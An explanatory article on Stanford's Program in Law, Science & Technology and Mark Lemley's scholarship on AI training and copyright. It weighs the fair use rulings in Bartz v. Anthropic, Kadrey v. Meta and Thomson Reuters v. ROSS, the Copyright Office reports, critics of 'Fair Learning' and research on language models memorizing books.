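# Stanford's Program in Law, Science & Technology in AI governance: influence and criticism

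## What the Stanford program is and why copyright dominates the debate about it

The Stanford Program in Law, Science & Technology (LST), part of Stanford Law School in Silicon Valley, studies how law deals with science and new technology. It offers a master's degree, holds conferences and a speaker series, and brings together professors who work on patents, biotechnology, online speech and artificial intelligence (AI). Its director, Mark Lemley, is by the school's count the most-cited scholar of intellectual property law in the world. He has argued that training AI on copyrighted works without a license should generally be lawful (the permissive position), and his clients have included generative AI companies. Much of the attention LST gets in debates about AI governance, and most of the criticism, comes from this combination of scholarship and client work.

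### People and structure

Stanford Law School's home page for the program, *Stanford Program in Law, Science & Technology*, lists four aims. LST is to give every law student the chance to study these subjects, raise professional and public awareness of technical and ethical challenges, promote informed public policy on science and technology, and contribute to the international exchange of ideas. None of these aims commits the program to a view on copyright, so a lawyer for novelists and a lawyer for an AI company could both agree with all four.

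Lemley became director in 2004, according to his résumé. He came that year from the University of California, Berkeley, where he had co-directed a similar center. The executive director, Roland Vogl, is a lawyer who, according to Stanford Law School's *Roland Vogl*, concentrates on legal informatics, the use of computing in legal work. Nearly all the other people the school lists under LST also run something else at Stanford.

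| Person | Place in LST | Other post or field |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Lemley | Director | Professor of law; intellectual property, antitrust, AI |
| Roland Vogl | Executive director | Executive director of CodeX, a legal technology center |
| Daniel Ho | Faculty | Director of RegLab, which works with government agencies |
| Julian Nyarko | Faculty | Co-chair of the Stanford Law AI Initiative |
| Nathaniel Persily | Faculty | Co-chair of the Stanford Law AI Initiative |
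| Phillip Malone | Faculty | Director of the Juelsgaard intellectual property clinic |
| Henry Greely | Faculty | Director of the Center for Law and the Biosciences |
| Lisa Larrimore Ouellette | Faculty in the industry affiliate program | Associate dean for research |
| Ian Ballon | Program director | Executive director of the Stanford Center for the Digital Economy; partner in private practice |

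The program's boundaries are hard to draw. Stanford Law School's *LLM in Law, Science & Technology*, a page for applicants to the master's degree, describes LST as an umbrella that includes six other programs and centers, among them CodeX and the Center for Internet and Society. Part of that list may be out of date, since it still describes a database of patent and copyright lawsuits as a future project. The law school also shares CodeX with the computer science department. CodeX's *Legal Empowerment through Information Technology* places the center between the two and describes its main subject as computational law, which means writing legal rules in a form that a computer can apply.

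Stanford Law School presents the Stanford Law AI Initiative as the hub for all of the school's AI centers, labs and clinics. The school's *Affiliated Organizations* page lists LST as one member of that hub, on the same level as CodeX, RegLab and the Juelsgaard clinic, but another page lists CodeX as part of LST. The structure determines who gets the credit and the blame for what people at these organizations write.

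### Whose work counts as LST's

LST can fairly list Ho among its faculty, but its claim on his regulatory work is weak. He sat on the committee that advised the White House on AI and was a senior adviser on responsible AI at the Department of Labor, but these roles don't show that LST advised the federal government. Stanford Law School's *Daniel E. Ho* describes his projects with the Internal Revenue Service, the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies as work done with RegLab, and mentions no LST post. The school also credits RegLab's experts with advising Congress and the White House budget office on proposed AI policies. RegLab has its own team of engineers and social scientists, and pays for its work with philanthropic gifts.

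Joint research is also hard to attribute to LST. Lemley's résumé lists a 2025 paper on getting language models to reproduce passages of copyrighted books, which he wrote with Ho and several computer scientists, including A. Feder Cooper and Percy Liang. Only two of its authors belong to LST's circle.

The Juelsgaard Intellectual Property and Innovation Clinic is a course in which students represent real clients under supervision, so the arguments it makes for them are not necessarily its own or LST's. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) describes an amicus brief (one filed by someone who is not a party to the case) in a dispute between Thomson Reuters and the startup ROSS Intelligence. A student wrote it with Malone and another supervising attorney on behalf of six legal research platforms. They argued that ROSS had acted lawfully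 in training a legal search tool on material that contained Thomson Reuters's summaries of points of law. The clinic's other clients have included an artists' collective, a music licensing service and AI safety researchers who wanted to know their legal risks, according to Stanford Law School's *About the Juelsgaard Clinic*.

Scholars at many universities share the permissive position, so criticism of it applies to more than Stanford. The *Amicus Brief of Intellectual Property Law Professors* (2025), filed in a case that authors had brought against Meta, argued that training could be lawful even if Meta had obtained the works without permission, as TorrentFreak's *Training AI Using ‘Pirated’ Content Can Be Fair Use, Law Professors Argue* reported. One of the professors' lawyers was Rebecca Tushnet of Harvard.

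The sensible rule is to credit individuals by name and use "LST" only for what the program does as an institution. The program offers a degree, holds events, and has industry affiliates, which are companies and law firms that pay it an annual fee ($100,000 for a company, according to Stanford Law School's *LST Industry Affiliate Program*). Under this rule, very little of the record on AI law can be credited to LST.

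The same rule partly explains why copyright takes up so much of the debate. If RegLab is credited with the agency work and CodeX with the legal technology, the work still closely tied to LST is mostly on intellectual property. That is the main field of both Lemley and the clinic, and the school says LST runs its own programs on it. Copyright is also the subject of the lawsuits over AI training. In the pre-publication version of its report on such training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office counted dozens of pending cases and more than 10,000 public comments. Some commenters warned that license fees would cripple American AI, while others expected unlicensed training to put artists out of work.

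### What gets copied

A generative AI model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. Developers repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far its results are from the expected ones, and adjust the weights slightly. If the examples are books and news articles, someone has to copy them first.

According to the Copyright Office, developers download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and make filtered versions of the collection. They then copy the finished dataset to faster storage, and the computer makes temporary copies of portions of it while feeding them to the model in batches. Most commenters, including those who favor the AI companies, accepted or did not dispute that collecting the data involves copying in the legal sense. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo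 that copying. It is less clear whether the temporary copies count, because a copy must last for more than a "transitory duration" to qualify, and one appeals court found 1.2 seconds too short. That doubt may not matter much, since developers also make many longer-lasting copies.

Some products copy works again after training. A chatbot that looks up a news article to answer a question copies the article at that moment, and the Copyright Office treats this as separate from the copying done in training.

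A copyright owner who can show that a company copied original expression has the start of an infringement case. The company's main defense is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, and the company must prove that it applies.

### The four fair use factors

Congress wrote four factors into the Copyright Act, and judges weigh them together, case by case. The U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* explains them in plain terms:

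1. **Purpose and character of the use.** Noncommercial uses do better than commercial ones. So does transformative use, which has a further purpose or a different character from the original and does not substitute for it.
2. **Nature of the work.** Copying a novel or a song is harder to justify than copying a technical article.
3. **Amount used.** Copying a small part is easier to defend, although courts have sometimes allowed copying of the whole and sometimes condemned copying of a short but central passage.
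4. **Effect on the market.** Courts ask whether the use displaces sales of the original, and whether it would do substantial harm if it became widespread.

Google Books is the usual example. Google scanned more than twenty million library books without permission or payment, made them searchable, and showed users only short snippets. The Authors Guild sued, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Google. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc.* summarizes the court's reasoning. The court found the purpose of the search function transformative because it gave the public information about the books without providing a substantial substitute for them. Copying entire books did not defeat the fair use defense, since Google limited what users could see. The judges accepted that some sales might be lost, but thought disjointed snippets were a poor replacement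 for a book.

AI training resembles this case up to a point. Developers also copy whole works and mostly do not show them to anyone. The venture capital firm a16z told the Copyright Office that online book search would not exist without fair use, and that AI deserves the same treatment. But Google's tool helped people find books, while a language model can write text that competes with them, an objection the film industry's trade association raised in its comments. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, has since told the court hearing the OpenAI cases that Google Books is distinguishable and that training has no transformative purpose.

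The two sides disagree most about the fourth factor. Both agree that a lost sale counts as harm. Rightsholders would also count lost license fees and market dilution, the theory that AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even when none of them copies a particular work.

### Training, model and output

"Does AI infringe copyright?" is really three questions, and a person can consistently give a different answer to each.

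The question about *training* is whether the developer infringed by copying works to build the model. The parties mostly agree that the copying happened, so the answer depends almost entirely on fair use. The Copyright Office would have courts assess the different uses separately, so initial training might be fair and a later use of the same articles unfair. It adds that because training is rarely an end in itself, a court must also consider what the finished system is for.

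Whether the trained model is itself an unlawful copy depends on memorization, the encoding of specific training text in the weights strongly enough that the model can reproduce it. Getting the model to do so is called extraction. The Office gives an example from images, in which researchers entered the name "Ann Graham Lotz" and a model returned a near-identical version of a portrait from its training data. The portrait must have been in the weights in some form. Weights can contain a copy even though they are only numbers, because a compressed photograph on a computer is only numbers too.

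The advocacy group Public Knowledge responded that one image model cannot contain all its training images, because its weights take up about 4 gigabytes and the images about 80,000. That is correct, but the model could still contain some of them, and the owner of a memorized portrait needs to show only that it contains that portrait. The Copyright Office's test is whether the weights retain substantial protected expression from the work at issue, so the answer depends on evidence about the particular model and work. The answer matters in practice because, if the weights are a copy, everyone who downloads them makes another, and users had downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than 6 million times in a single month.

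The question about output is whether a particular response infringes. Users have obtained near-exact film stills, recognizable characters and passages of news stories from AI systems, and the Office thinks such outputs likely infringe. It has put off the question of who is liable for them.

The ROSS case shows that training can infringe copyright even when the output does not. ROSS's users saw only the text of judicial opinions and never the summaries, so the dispute was over training. ROSS lost on appeal, though the judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Output can also affect whether training is fair, according to Edward Lee, a law professor who agreed with two early rulings for AI companies. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that if a model routinely regurgitates protected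 text, even the training may be unfair.

Lemley has published on more than one of these questions. "Fair Learning", his 2021 article with Bryan Casey, is about training, while his later papers with Cooper and others are about memorization, an awkward subject for AI companies. Calling his work pro-industry is therefore unclear without specifying the question.

### The three disputes

Critics and defenders of the Stanford scholars disagree about whether the scholars' influence is real. Lemley's work is cited very often, but a judge may cite an article in passing or for a conclusion the court would have reached anyway.

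They also disagree about whether the scholarship is one-sided. Critics say it gives too much weight to the benefits of training and too little to the harm to authors, especially market dilution. The memorization research is the obvious evidence against that criticism.

They also disagree about whether industry ties matter. Lemley's clients are a personal tie, while LST's affiliate fees are an institutional one. Neither shows by itself that money changed what anyone wrote, and a scholar who already held the permissive position would be a natural choice of lawyer for an AI company.

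## How much courts and agencies have used its scholarship

In June 2025, two federal judges in California issued the first rulings on whether training a generative AI model on books is fair use. Each ruled for the AI company on that question, the outcome Lemley's scholarship favors, but neither cited Lemley or anyone else on LST's faculty.

The clearest evidence that a court or agency has used the program's scholarship is a citation in a ruling or official report, provided it supports a point that mattered. A citation in a party's brief or an amicus brief is weaker evidence, since it shows only that a lawyer found the work useful. A ruling that agrees with a scholar without citing the work is weaker still, because the judge may have reached the same conclusion from precedent or the parties' arguments. A scholar who helps win a case as counsel has influenced the law, but as an advocate for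 a client rather than through scholarship.

Courts have cited Lemley's work more than 300 times, including 19 citations by the Supreme Court. The total reflects his standing across patents, antitrust and many other subjects, so it does not measure his influence on AI law. "Fair Learning", his main article on AI training, only came out in 2021. A passing mention also counts the same as a citation that helped decide a case. A useful count would cover only rulings and reports on AI, and record the purpose of each citation.

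### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Later it bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on each use separately in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). He held that training was fair use, and so was replacing purchased print books with scans. Keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not, even if Anthropic trained models on some of them, and he left that claim for trial.

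Alsup relied on statutes and earlier cases and cited no law review articles or treatises, so the absence of "Fair Learning" is poor evidence that he disagreed with it. But nothing in the text justifies crediting Lemley either.

Alsup's reasoning is still close to Lemley's. Lemley and Casey argued that copyright law should generally let machines learn from protected works, much as it lets people. Alsup called it "unthinkable" to charge readers each time they recalled a book or drew on it in their own writing. The plaintiffs also complained that AI would produce an explosion of competing works. Alsup assumed that it would, but answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect, and that the Copyright Act does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

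Alsup did not need Lemley for the comparison with human learning, because the plaintiffs had already argued that training Claude was like training a person to read and write. They claimed that they could therefore refuse permission. Alsup used the comparison against them, since authors have no right to stop people from learning from their books.

The facts also helped Anthropic. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy, and Anthropic had installed filters to prevent that. Alsup assumed that the models had memorized the authors' books and still found the training to be fair use, but he said the case would have been different if the output had infringed.

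Lemley had also represented Anthropic in the litigation, as Lemley and Cooper disclosed in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). If his ideas reached the judge, they may have come through the company's lawyers rather than his articles.

### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled on a suit against Meta, another of Lemley's former clients. Meta had trained its Llama models on books by the thirteen plaintiffs, who included the comedian Sarah Silverman. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Chhabria found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta. But he expected that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in most cases. He explained that Meta won because these plaintiffs had made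 the wrong arguments and had no meaningful evidence for the right one.

Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book. A model might reproduce the book, but neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. Authors might lose license fees for training, but he called that argument circular, because every fair use deprives the owner of a fee for that use. Alsup had also refused to count lost license fees.

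Chhabria thought market dilution was the argument that could win. He wrote that a model trained on biographies might not hurt sales of Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* but could hurt sales of lesser-known books about Lyndon Johnson. AI novels could keep the next Agatha Christie from selling enough books to go on writing, even if they never displaced Christie herself. He expected news articles to be more vulnerable than most novels, since readers care less about who wrote them.

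Meta replied that competition from works that don't copy anyone is legitimate. It relied on *Sega v. Accolade*, in which a game company had copied a console maker's code to learn how to make compatible games. Alsup had cited the same case for the principle that copyright does not shield authors from competition. Chhabria considered that case different because the game company wanted only the functional parts of the code, while a language model writes better because it has trained on authors' creative expression. He also rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because a single person with an AI model can generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity.

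Market dilution is still hard to prove. Chhabria would compare the current market with one in which companies had trained language models without copyrighted books, rather than one with no language models, so authors must show that the copying made the model a stronger competitor. The plaintiffs had not shown that Llama could write books that competed with theirs, or how many sales they stood to lose. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on their sales after the release of Llama 3.

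Alsup's ruling is much closer to Lemley's view than Chhabria's is. Chhabria's remarks on dilution are not a holding, since Meta won anyway, and neither judge's ruling binds other courts. Still, Chhabria gave future plaintiffs a list of what to prove.

On piracy, by contrast, Chhabria was the more lenient of the two judges. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use that training could not excuse. Chhabria thought a court must consider the downloading in light of its purpose, which was training.

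Unlike Alsup, Chhabria cited scholarship, including William Patry's treatise on fair use, the Nimmer treatise on copyright, and an article by Judge Pierre Leval on the purpose of fair use. If any professor's work on AI shaped the text of the order, it was that of Matthew Sag of Emory University, who distinguishes direct from indirect substitution. Chhabria cited Sag's distinction to explain market dilution, but rejected his conclusion that only infringing output can cause harm that counts.

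"Fair Learning" reached the court through the *Amicus Brief of Intellectual Property Law Professors*, which Sag and three other professors, none of them at Stanford, signed in support of Meta. They cited Lemley and Casey once, near the end, for the point that gaps in licensed datasets lead machine-learning systems to make worse decisions. Chhabria cited the brief only to disagree with it about market dilution. He also found it hard to believe that a licensing market could not develop. If one did develop, the gaps that worried Lemley and Casey would be smaller.

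The comparison with human learning again came from the authors' side in this case. A different group of copyright professors argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta's purpose was the same as any reader's and not transformative. Chhabria disagreed, because people do not read by predicting missing words billions of times. Lawyers and academics opposing Lemley's side also use the analogy, so it is not a reliable sign of his influence.

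### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

Stanford was more directly involved in the ROSS case, where its Juelsgaard clinic filed a brief for six legal research platforms. The litigation had already changed direction once by then. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), a ruling from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, Judge Stephanos Bibas largely refused to decide the case without a trial because the parties disputed too many of the facts. He left fair use to a jury, as Knowing Machines' *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains.

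In February 2025 Bibas revised that opinion and ruled for Thomson Reuters. According to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, no US court had ruled on fair use in AI training before. Bibas found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 of Thomson Reuters's headnotes, which are legal summaries. Lemley and Cooper write that the fair use defense failed mainly because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service.

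ROSS appealed. Stanford Law School's website hosts the *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), which appears to be the clinic's. The brief's signatories argued that individual headnotes are not original enough for copyright. They also invoked the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. On fair use, they argued that ROSS's use was transformative and that Bibas should have given more weight to the nature of the headnotes.

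On September 29, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit disagreed on both copyright and fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court that the headnotes had a creative spark and that ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly. ROSS's contractor had written about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. ROSS then ran advertisements comparing its product with Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

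So the side the clinic supported lost on every issue the panel decided. That outcome doesn't support the idea that Stanford's advocates shaped this part of AI law, although a losing brief can still improve a court's reasoning. Credit would have been hard to assign even if ROSS had won, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association had also backed it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*.

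The ruling may also matter less for chatbots than it first seems. Montgomery-Reeves called it an ordinary copyright case about a system that was not generative AI, and Alsup had already distinguished Bibas's decision because it did not involve generative AI. ROSS has since asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" throughout, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

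### The Copyright Office

The Copyright Office published two reports on generative AI in 2025. In the January report, on whether people can copyright what they make with AI, the Office concluded that prompts alone do not generally give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. That conclusion has little bearing on the permissive position, which is about training.

In its May report on training, the Office expected some training to be fair use and some not. But it disagreed with the permissive side, including Lemley, on two important points. It rejected the argument that training is fair because it resembles human learning, and it accepted that market dilution can count as harm under the fourth factor. A count of the Office's citations to Lemley would therefore not measure how much it agreed with him.

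Lemley has in turn criticized the Office's position on memorization. The Office reasoned that a model's weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy too. Lemley and Cooper object that it declared this "without case support". They accept that models memorize text, but dispute that memorized text is automatically a "copy" in the legal sense. Weights store statistical relationships, and a model may produce a memorized passage on one attempt and not on the next. They expect courts to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

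US courts have rejected claims that a model is a derivative work simply because of its training data, but according to Lemley and Cooper, the courts have not yet decided whether memorized text makes the model itself a copy. Foreign courts have disagreed. In November 2025, a court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while the High Court in England found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

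A lack of American cases doesn't make the Office wrong, though. Lemley and Cooper have no ruling to rely on either, and they call the existing statute and case law largely unhelpful. They also cite other scholars who agree with the Office that weights can be copies. Their article could become influential because the question is open, but so far it is a criticism of an agency rather than evidence that one has followed Stanford's advice.

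Even the functional test would not always favor AI companies. If a text is easy to extract from a model, Lemley and Cooper would expect a court to find that the model contains a copy, whether or not a user has ever asked for it, though the developer could still argue fair use.

### The OpenAI cases

The New York lawsuits against OpenAI may test what *Bartz* and *Kadrey* left open. Lemley and Cooper note that in 2025 the court there declined to dismiss claims that some of OpenAI's outputs were substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works. Alsup had no such allegation before him in *Bartz*, and in *Kadrey* Chhabria saw no sign that Llama could reproduce a meaningful part of any plaintiff's book.

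The Justice Department, groups of academics and industry bodies such as the Copyright Alliance filed briefs in the OpenAI litigation in 2026. Similarity to Lemley's work would not show that he had influenced a brief, since so many others share his permissive position. A citation to him would be stronger evidence of influence, but as with the professors' brief in *Kadrey*, it would matter little unless the judge took up the point.

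Government support may not decide these cases either. During its appeal, ROSS pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement on AI. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support a fair use defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, and the panel later ruled for Thomson Reuters.

### Outside copyright

Lemley has co-written several papers on other parts of AI law. "Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?" is about who should be liable for dangerous or defamatory output, and "Freedom of Speech and AI Output" is about how far the First Amendment protects such output. In "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions", he and Peter Henderson doubt that developers can enforce many of the limits they place on the use of their models. "Coopting Disruption" is about how large technology companies neutralize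 startups that might have replaced them. These subjects reach further into AI governance than copyright does, but evidence of influence would have to be something like a ruling on a chatbot's defamatory statement, or a merger decision, that relied on one of the papers.

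## Whether its scholarship is too permissive about training data

Critics who call the Stanford scholarship too permissive are criticizing Lemley and his co-authors, not LST as an institution. The central text, Lemley and Casey's *Fair Learning*, came out in 2021, before ChatGPT. Most of its examples are systems that recognize things, such as self-driving cars, rather than systems that generate text.

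### The argument of "Fair Learning"

Lemley and Casey start by noting that nearly every training set contains copyrighted works, because copyright automatically covers almost anything longer than a sentence and lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. People have always been free to learn from such works, since reading a book or looking at a painting isn't one of the acts the law reserves to the copyright owner. Machine learning, however, requires making a copy. To get at a work's facts and ideas, which nobody owns, a developer has to copy the whole work, including its protected expression.

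Lemley and Casey argue that the reason for the copying should matter. For example, a company building a self-driving car copies a photograph of a stop sign to teach the car what stop signs look like, and has no interest in the photographer's lighting. Where the purpose is to learn the unprotected parts of a work, they would presume that the first fair use factor favors the developer. They would apply this presumption even when the developer copies a work of fiction in full, although the second and third factors would normally count against such copying. In their view, the fourth factor should outweigh the presumption only if the use directly interferes with the owner's core market, and a lost chance to sell training licenses would not meet that test.

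Lemley and Casey also argue that licensing is impractical. A training set may contain works by millions of people, and most photographs carry no information about who owns them, so a developer can't find all the owners, let alone bargain with them. Using the works without permission is risky too, since courts can award up to $150,000 per work whatever the actual loss. Lemley and Casey conclude that enforcing copyright would block the training, or leave it to companies such as Google and Facebook that had already collected data for other purposes, without getting authors paid. They add that gaps in training data lead to worse decisions, for example by facial recognition systems that perform poorly on small racial groups.

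They did not extend the presumption to all training. They wrote that the question becomes much tougher when a developer trains a system to make a song in the style of Ariana Grande, because the developer then wants the expression. Such training might still be fair, since people also learn music by singing other people's songs, but the output could compete with the originals. The article is therefore most permissive about systems that recognize things, while most current lawsuits are about systems that write, draw or compose.

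### The critics

In *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025), Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, attacks the premise that developers want only facts and patterns. She names Lemley and Casey repeatedly and uses their Ariana Grande example against the permissive position. Courts allowed the copying in *Sega* and the Google Books case because it served a purpose that did not depend on the works' expression, such as making compatible games or helping people search. Generative AI companies, by contrast, copy novels and songs to produce more writing and music.

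Charlesworth also claims, too strongly, that a model stores its training works token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and relies on them to generate text. Researchers have been unable to recover many works from models trained on them. But the point about expression doesn't depend on storage, because an author's prose can make a model write better even if the model can't repeat a line of it. That point is the most serious objection to applying "Fair Learning" to generative AI, and Lemley and Casey had partly conceded it in advance.

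Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, questions whether people learn from protected works for free. By the paper's estimate, American households own about 14.3 billion books and bought the vast majority of them. A novelist who photocopied a library's copy of a novel to study it could not claim fair use by promising never to imitate it. Even universities cannot rely on fair use for everything they copy for students. When academic publishers sued Georgia State University over 48 book excerpts it had given to students, the court found that 37 were fair use and 11 were not.

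This is a good argument for making developers buy the books, which is close to the line Alsup drew in *Bartz*. It is a weaker argument for making them pay again for a license to train, since a reader who has bought a novel owes nothing more for learning from it. Brauneis replies that training is probably not the same as reading, because algorithms exceed the human limits that copyright law assumes. He adds that it should not help developers that computers, unlike people, feel nothing when they process a work. Brauneis is mainly answering scholars other than Lemley and Casey, including Sag. He notes in a footnote that Lemley and Casey wrote as much about predictive AI as about generative AI, and left some questions about generative AI open.

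David Atkinson (2026), in *Unfair Learning*, argues that if copying is fair because the copier extracts ideas and makes something new, then people have a better claim to free books than machines do, since people forget most of what they read and can't write hundreds of novels a minute. In *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?*, a summary of the article, he concludes that neither people nor AI companies should get such an exemption. Although the article's title alludes to Lemley's work, the summary doesn't mention him and criticizes AI companies and their "academic allies" in general.

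Lemley and Casey had accepted part of this conclusion in 2021. They wrote that the law should not treat robots and humans differently, and they would have excused the Texaco scientists who photocopied journal articles for their data, although a court had refused to. Their principle would not permit all copying of books, because someone who copies a novel to enjoy it is consuming its expression. It is less clear how they would treat the person who most resembles a language model, an aspiring novelist who copies novels to study how they work.

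Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia, rejects the comparison with human learning. The Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* quotes an interview in which Ginsburg says that nobody would treat an art student as an infringer for sketching *Las Meninas*, but that AI systems make copies on a massive scale. The Alliance adds that the Copyright Act has no general exception for learning. The piece criticizes Alsup's ruling and doesn't name Lemley.

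Rejecting the analogy between machines and people only partly undermines "Fair Learning". Lemley and Casey say that training is fair because its value comes from the parts of a work that belong to the public, not because a machine is doing it. Evidence of lost sales would weaken their argument more, since they agreed that direct interference with an author's core market could defeat fair use. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), researchers gave models extra training on the complete works of individual authors and ran blind comparisons with excerpts by trained human writers. Both groups of readers decisively preferred the AI's excerpts. The experiment measured preference rather than sales, but it makes it more plausible that AI output could substitute for authors' work.

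Lemley's position on market harm has hardened. In 2021 he and Casey thought that competition from a generative system's output made fair use a closer question. In 2026 Lemley and Cooper cited Charlesworth among the advocates of market dilution and answered, "That is not the law." They rely on an appeals court ruling that allowed Connectix to sell software for playing PlayStation games on a computer, even though Sony could lose money to the competition. That precedent helps them, and fair use is not the main subject of their article. Still, the charge that Lemley's work is one-sided is strongest here, because the article answers the dilution argument briefly in a footnote, although Chhabria and the Copyright Office had both taken it seriously.

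### Whether developers could license the works

The claim that nobody could license a training set is harder to defend now than it was in 2021. Charlesworth lists deals that OpenAI has made since 2023 with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, News Corp and Dotdash Meredith. Reddit has agreed to let Google train on its data, and the film studio Lionsgate has partnered with the AI company Runway to train a model on Lionsgate's films and television shows. The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses journal articles and other texts, has extended its collective license to AI uses. Some startups are trying to calculate how much each source contributed to an output so that they can pay the source's owner.

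These deals also matter in court. Texaco lost partly because the Copyright Clearance Center was already selling licenses for the kind of photocopying Texaco's scientists did. The more training licenses companies buy, the easier it becomes for authors to argue that unlicensed training costs them income.

But the deals only partly refute Lemley and Casey. Most of the sellers are companies with large catalogs, while the hardest problem in "Fair Learning" was licensing from millions of people who each own a few photographs or posts. Lemley and Cooper now accept that developers might license some works, but still think they can't license everything. They cite the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, who argues that the value each book adds to a model is too small and uncertain to justify the cost of a deal. Licensing only the works a model has memorized would also be impractical, because finding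 them takes too much computing. One study used more than a year of processor time to test about 0.1% of the books in a single dataset.

Lemley's other reply concerns competition. In "Anticompetitive Acquiescence", he and Jacob Noti-Victor argue that licensing deals can entrench large firms, which can pay for archives that a startup or a university can't afford. "Fair Learning" had already raised a similar worry about Google and Facebook, and that worry fits Lemley's criticism of dominant technology companies in "Coopting Disruption". Bruni's *Training on Trial* (2026), a study of *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, reports the same argument from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and cites Lemley and Casey for the related warnings about transaction costs and poorer training data.

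The worry is reasonable, and one would not expect the largest AI companies to promote it. But it concerns who can afford a license, not whether authors deserve payment. Congress could address it with a compulsory license, which would let any developer use a work at a set price. Lemley and Casey mention that Congress has created such licenses for other uses, but don't develop the idea for the individual works in a training set.

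### The rest of the record

Some of Lemley's other work is much less favorable to AI companies. In "Foundation Models and Fair Use" (2023), he, Peter Henderson, Percy Liang and three other researchers warned that fair use might not cover everything a model does, particularly if its output resembled the training data. They ran extraction experiments and discussed ways to reduce the risk, such as filtering training data and outputs. Charlesworth cites the paper as an acknowledgment of the problem. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025), a position paper critical of AI companies, instead cites it alongside "Fair Learning" as a source for the companies' fair use defense, without indicating that it was a warning.

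The results of the memorization studies by Lemley, Ho, Cooper, Liang and others were less favorable to the companies. Lemley and Cooper write that the researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and measured the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. To rule out luck, they also tested books that the model could not have seen, such as sequels published after its training, and found probabilities no higher than about one in ten quadrillion.

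Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, scored above 95% throughout *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given a short piece of the opening, it generated nearly the entire 304-page book, with a 99.2% match to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American English. Given only the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, it produced hundreds of pages of that novel. Meta had also trained on *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the suit against the company, but the same procedure recovered no near-verbatim text from it. Two older Meta models had memorized less of *Harry Potter*, so results for one model may not hold for another.

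The people who published the *Harry Potter* result are hard to describe as mere advocates for AI companies. The studies help authors whose books a model can reproduce, but that answers only part of the charge. They don't help authors like Kadrey, whose work was used to train a model that doesn't reproduce it.

Lemley has also taken a publisher's side in court. In 2026 he led a scholars' brief supporting the newspaper company that sued the owner of the news app NewsBreak in *Emmerich v. Particle Media*. The brief shows that he does not defend every technology company accused of copying, but it is weak evidence about his views on training because the dispute is not over training a model.

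### When a model contains a copy

The test in "Probabilistic 'Copies'" depends on whether a work is straightforward to extract. Given the memorization findings, the first *Harry Potter* book in Llama 3.1 70B would probably qualify as a copy. A user can set the model to look for the most probable continuation instead of choosing at random, and the same prompt then produces the same text each time, much as opening a file does. At the other extreme, Microsoft Word contains every letter in *Harry Potter*, but a user can get the book out of it only by typing it in.

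The hard case is a passage that appears, on average, once in 1,000 tries. If the tries are independent, a user who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of seeing it at least once.

Lemley and Cooper doubt that a model contains a copy, in the legal sense, of a passage it generates once in 1,000 tries. The model did not contain the other 999 answers ready-made, so they see little reason to say that it contained this one. On their account, the model had what it needed to produce the passage, and the copy came into existence when the model generated it. They still call the passage memorized, because one in 1,000 is far more often than would be expected by chance.

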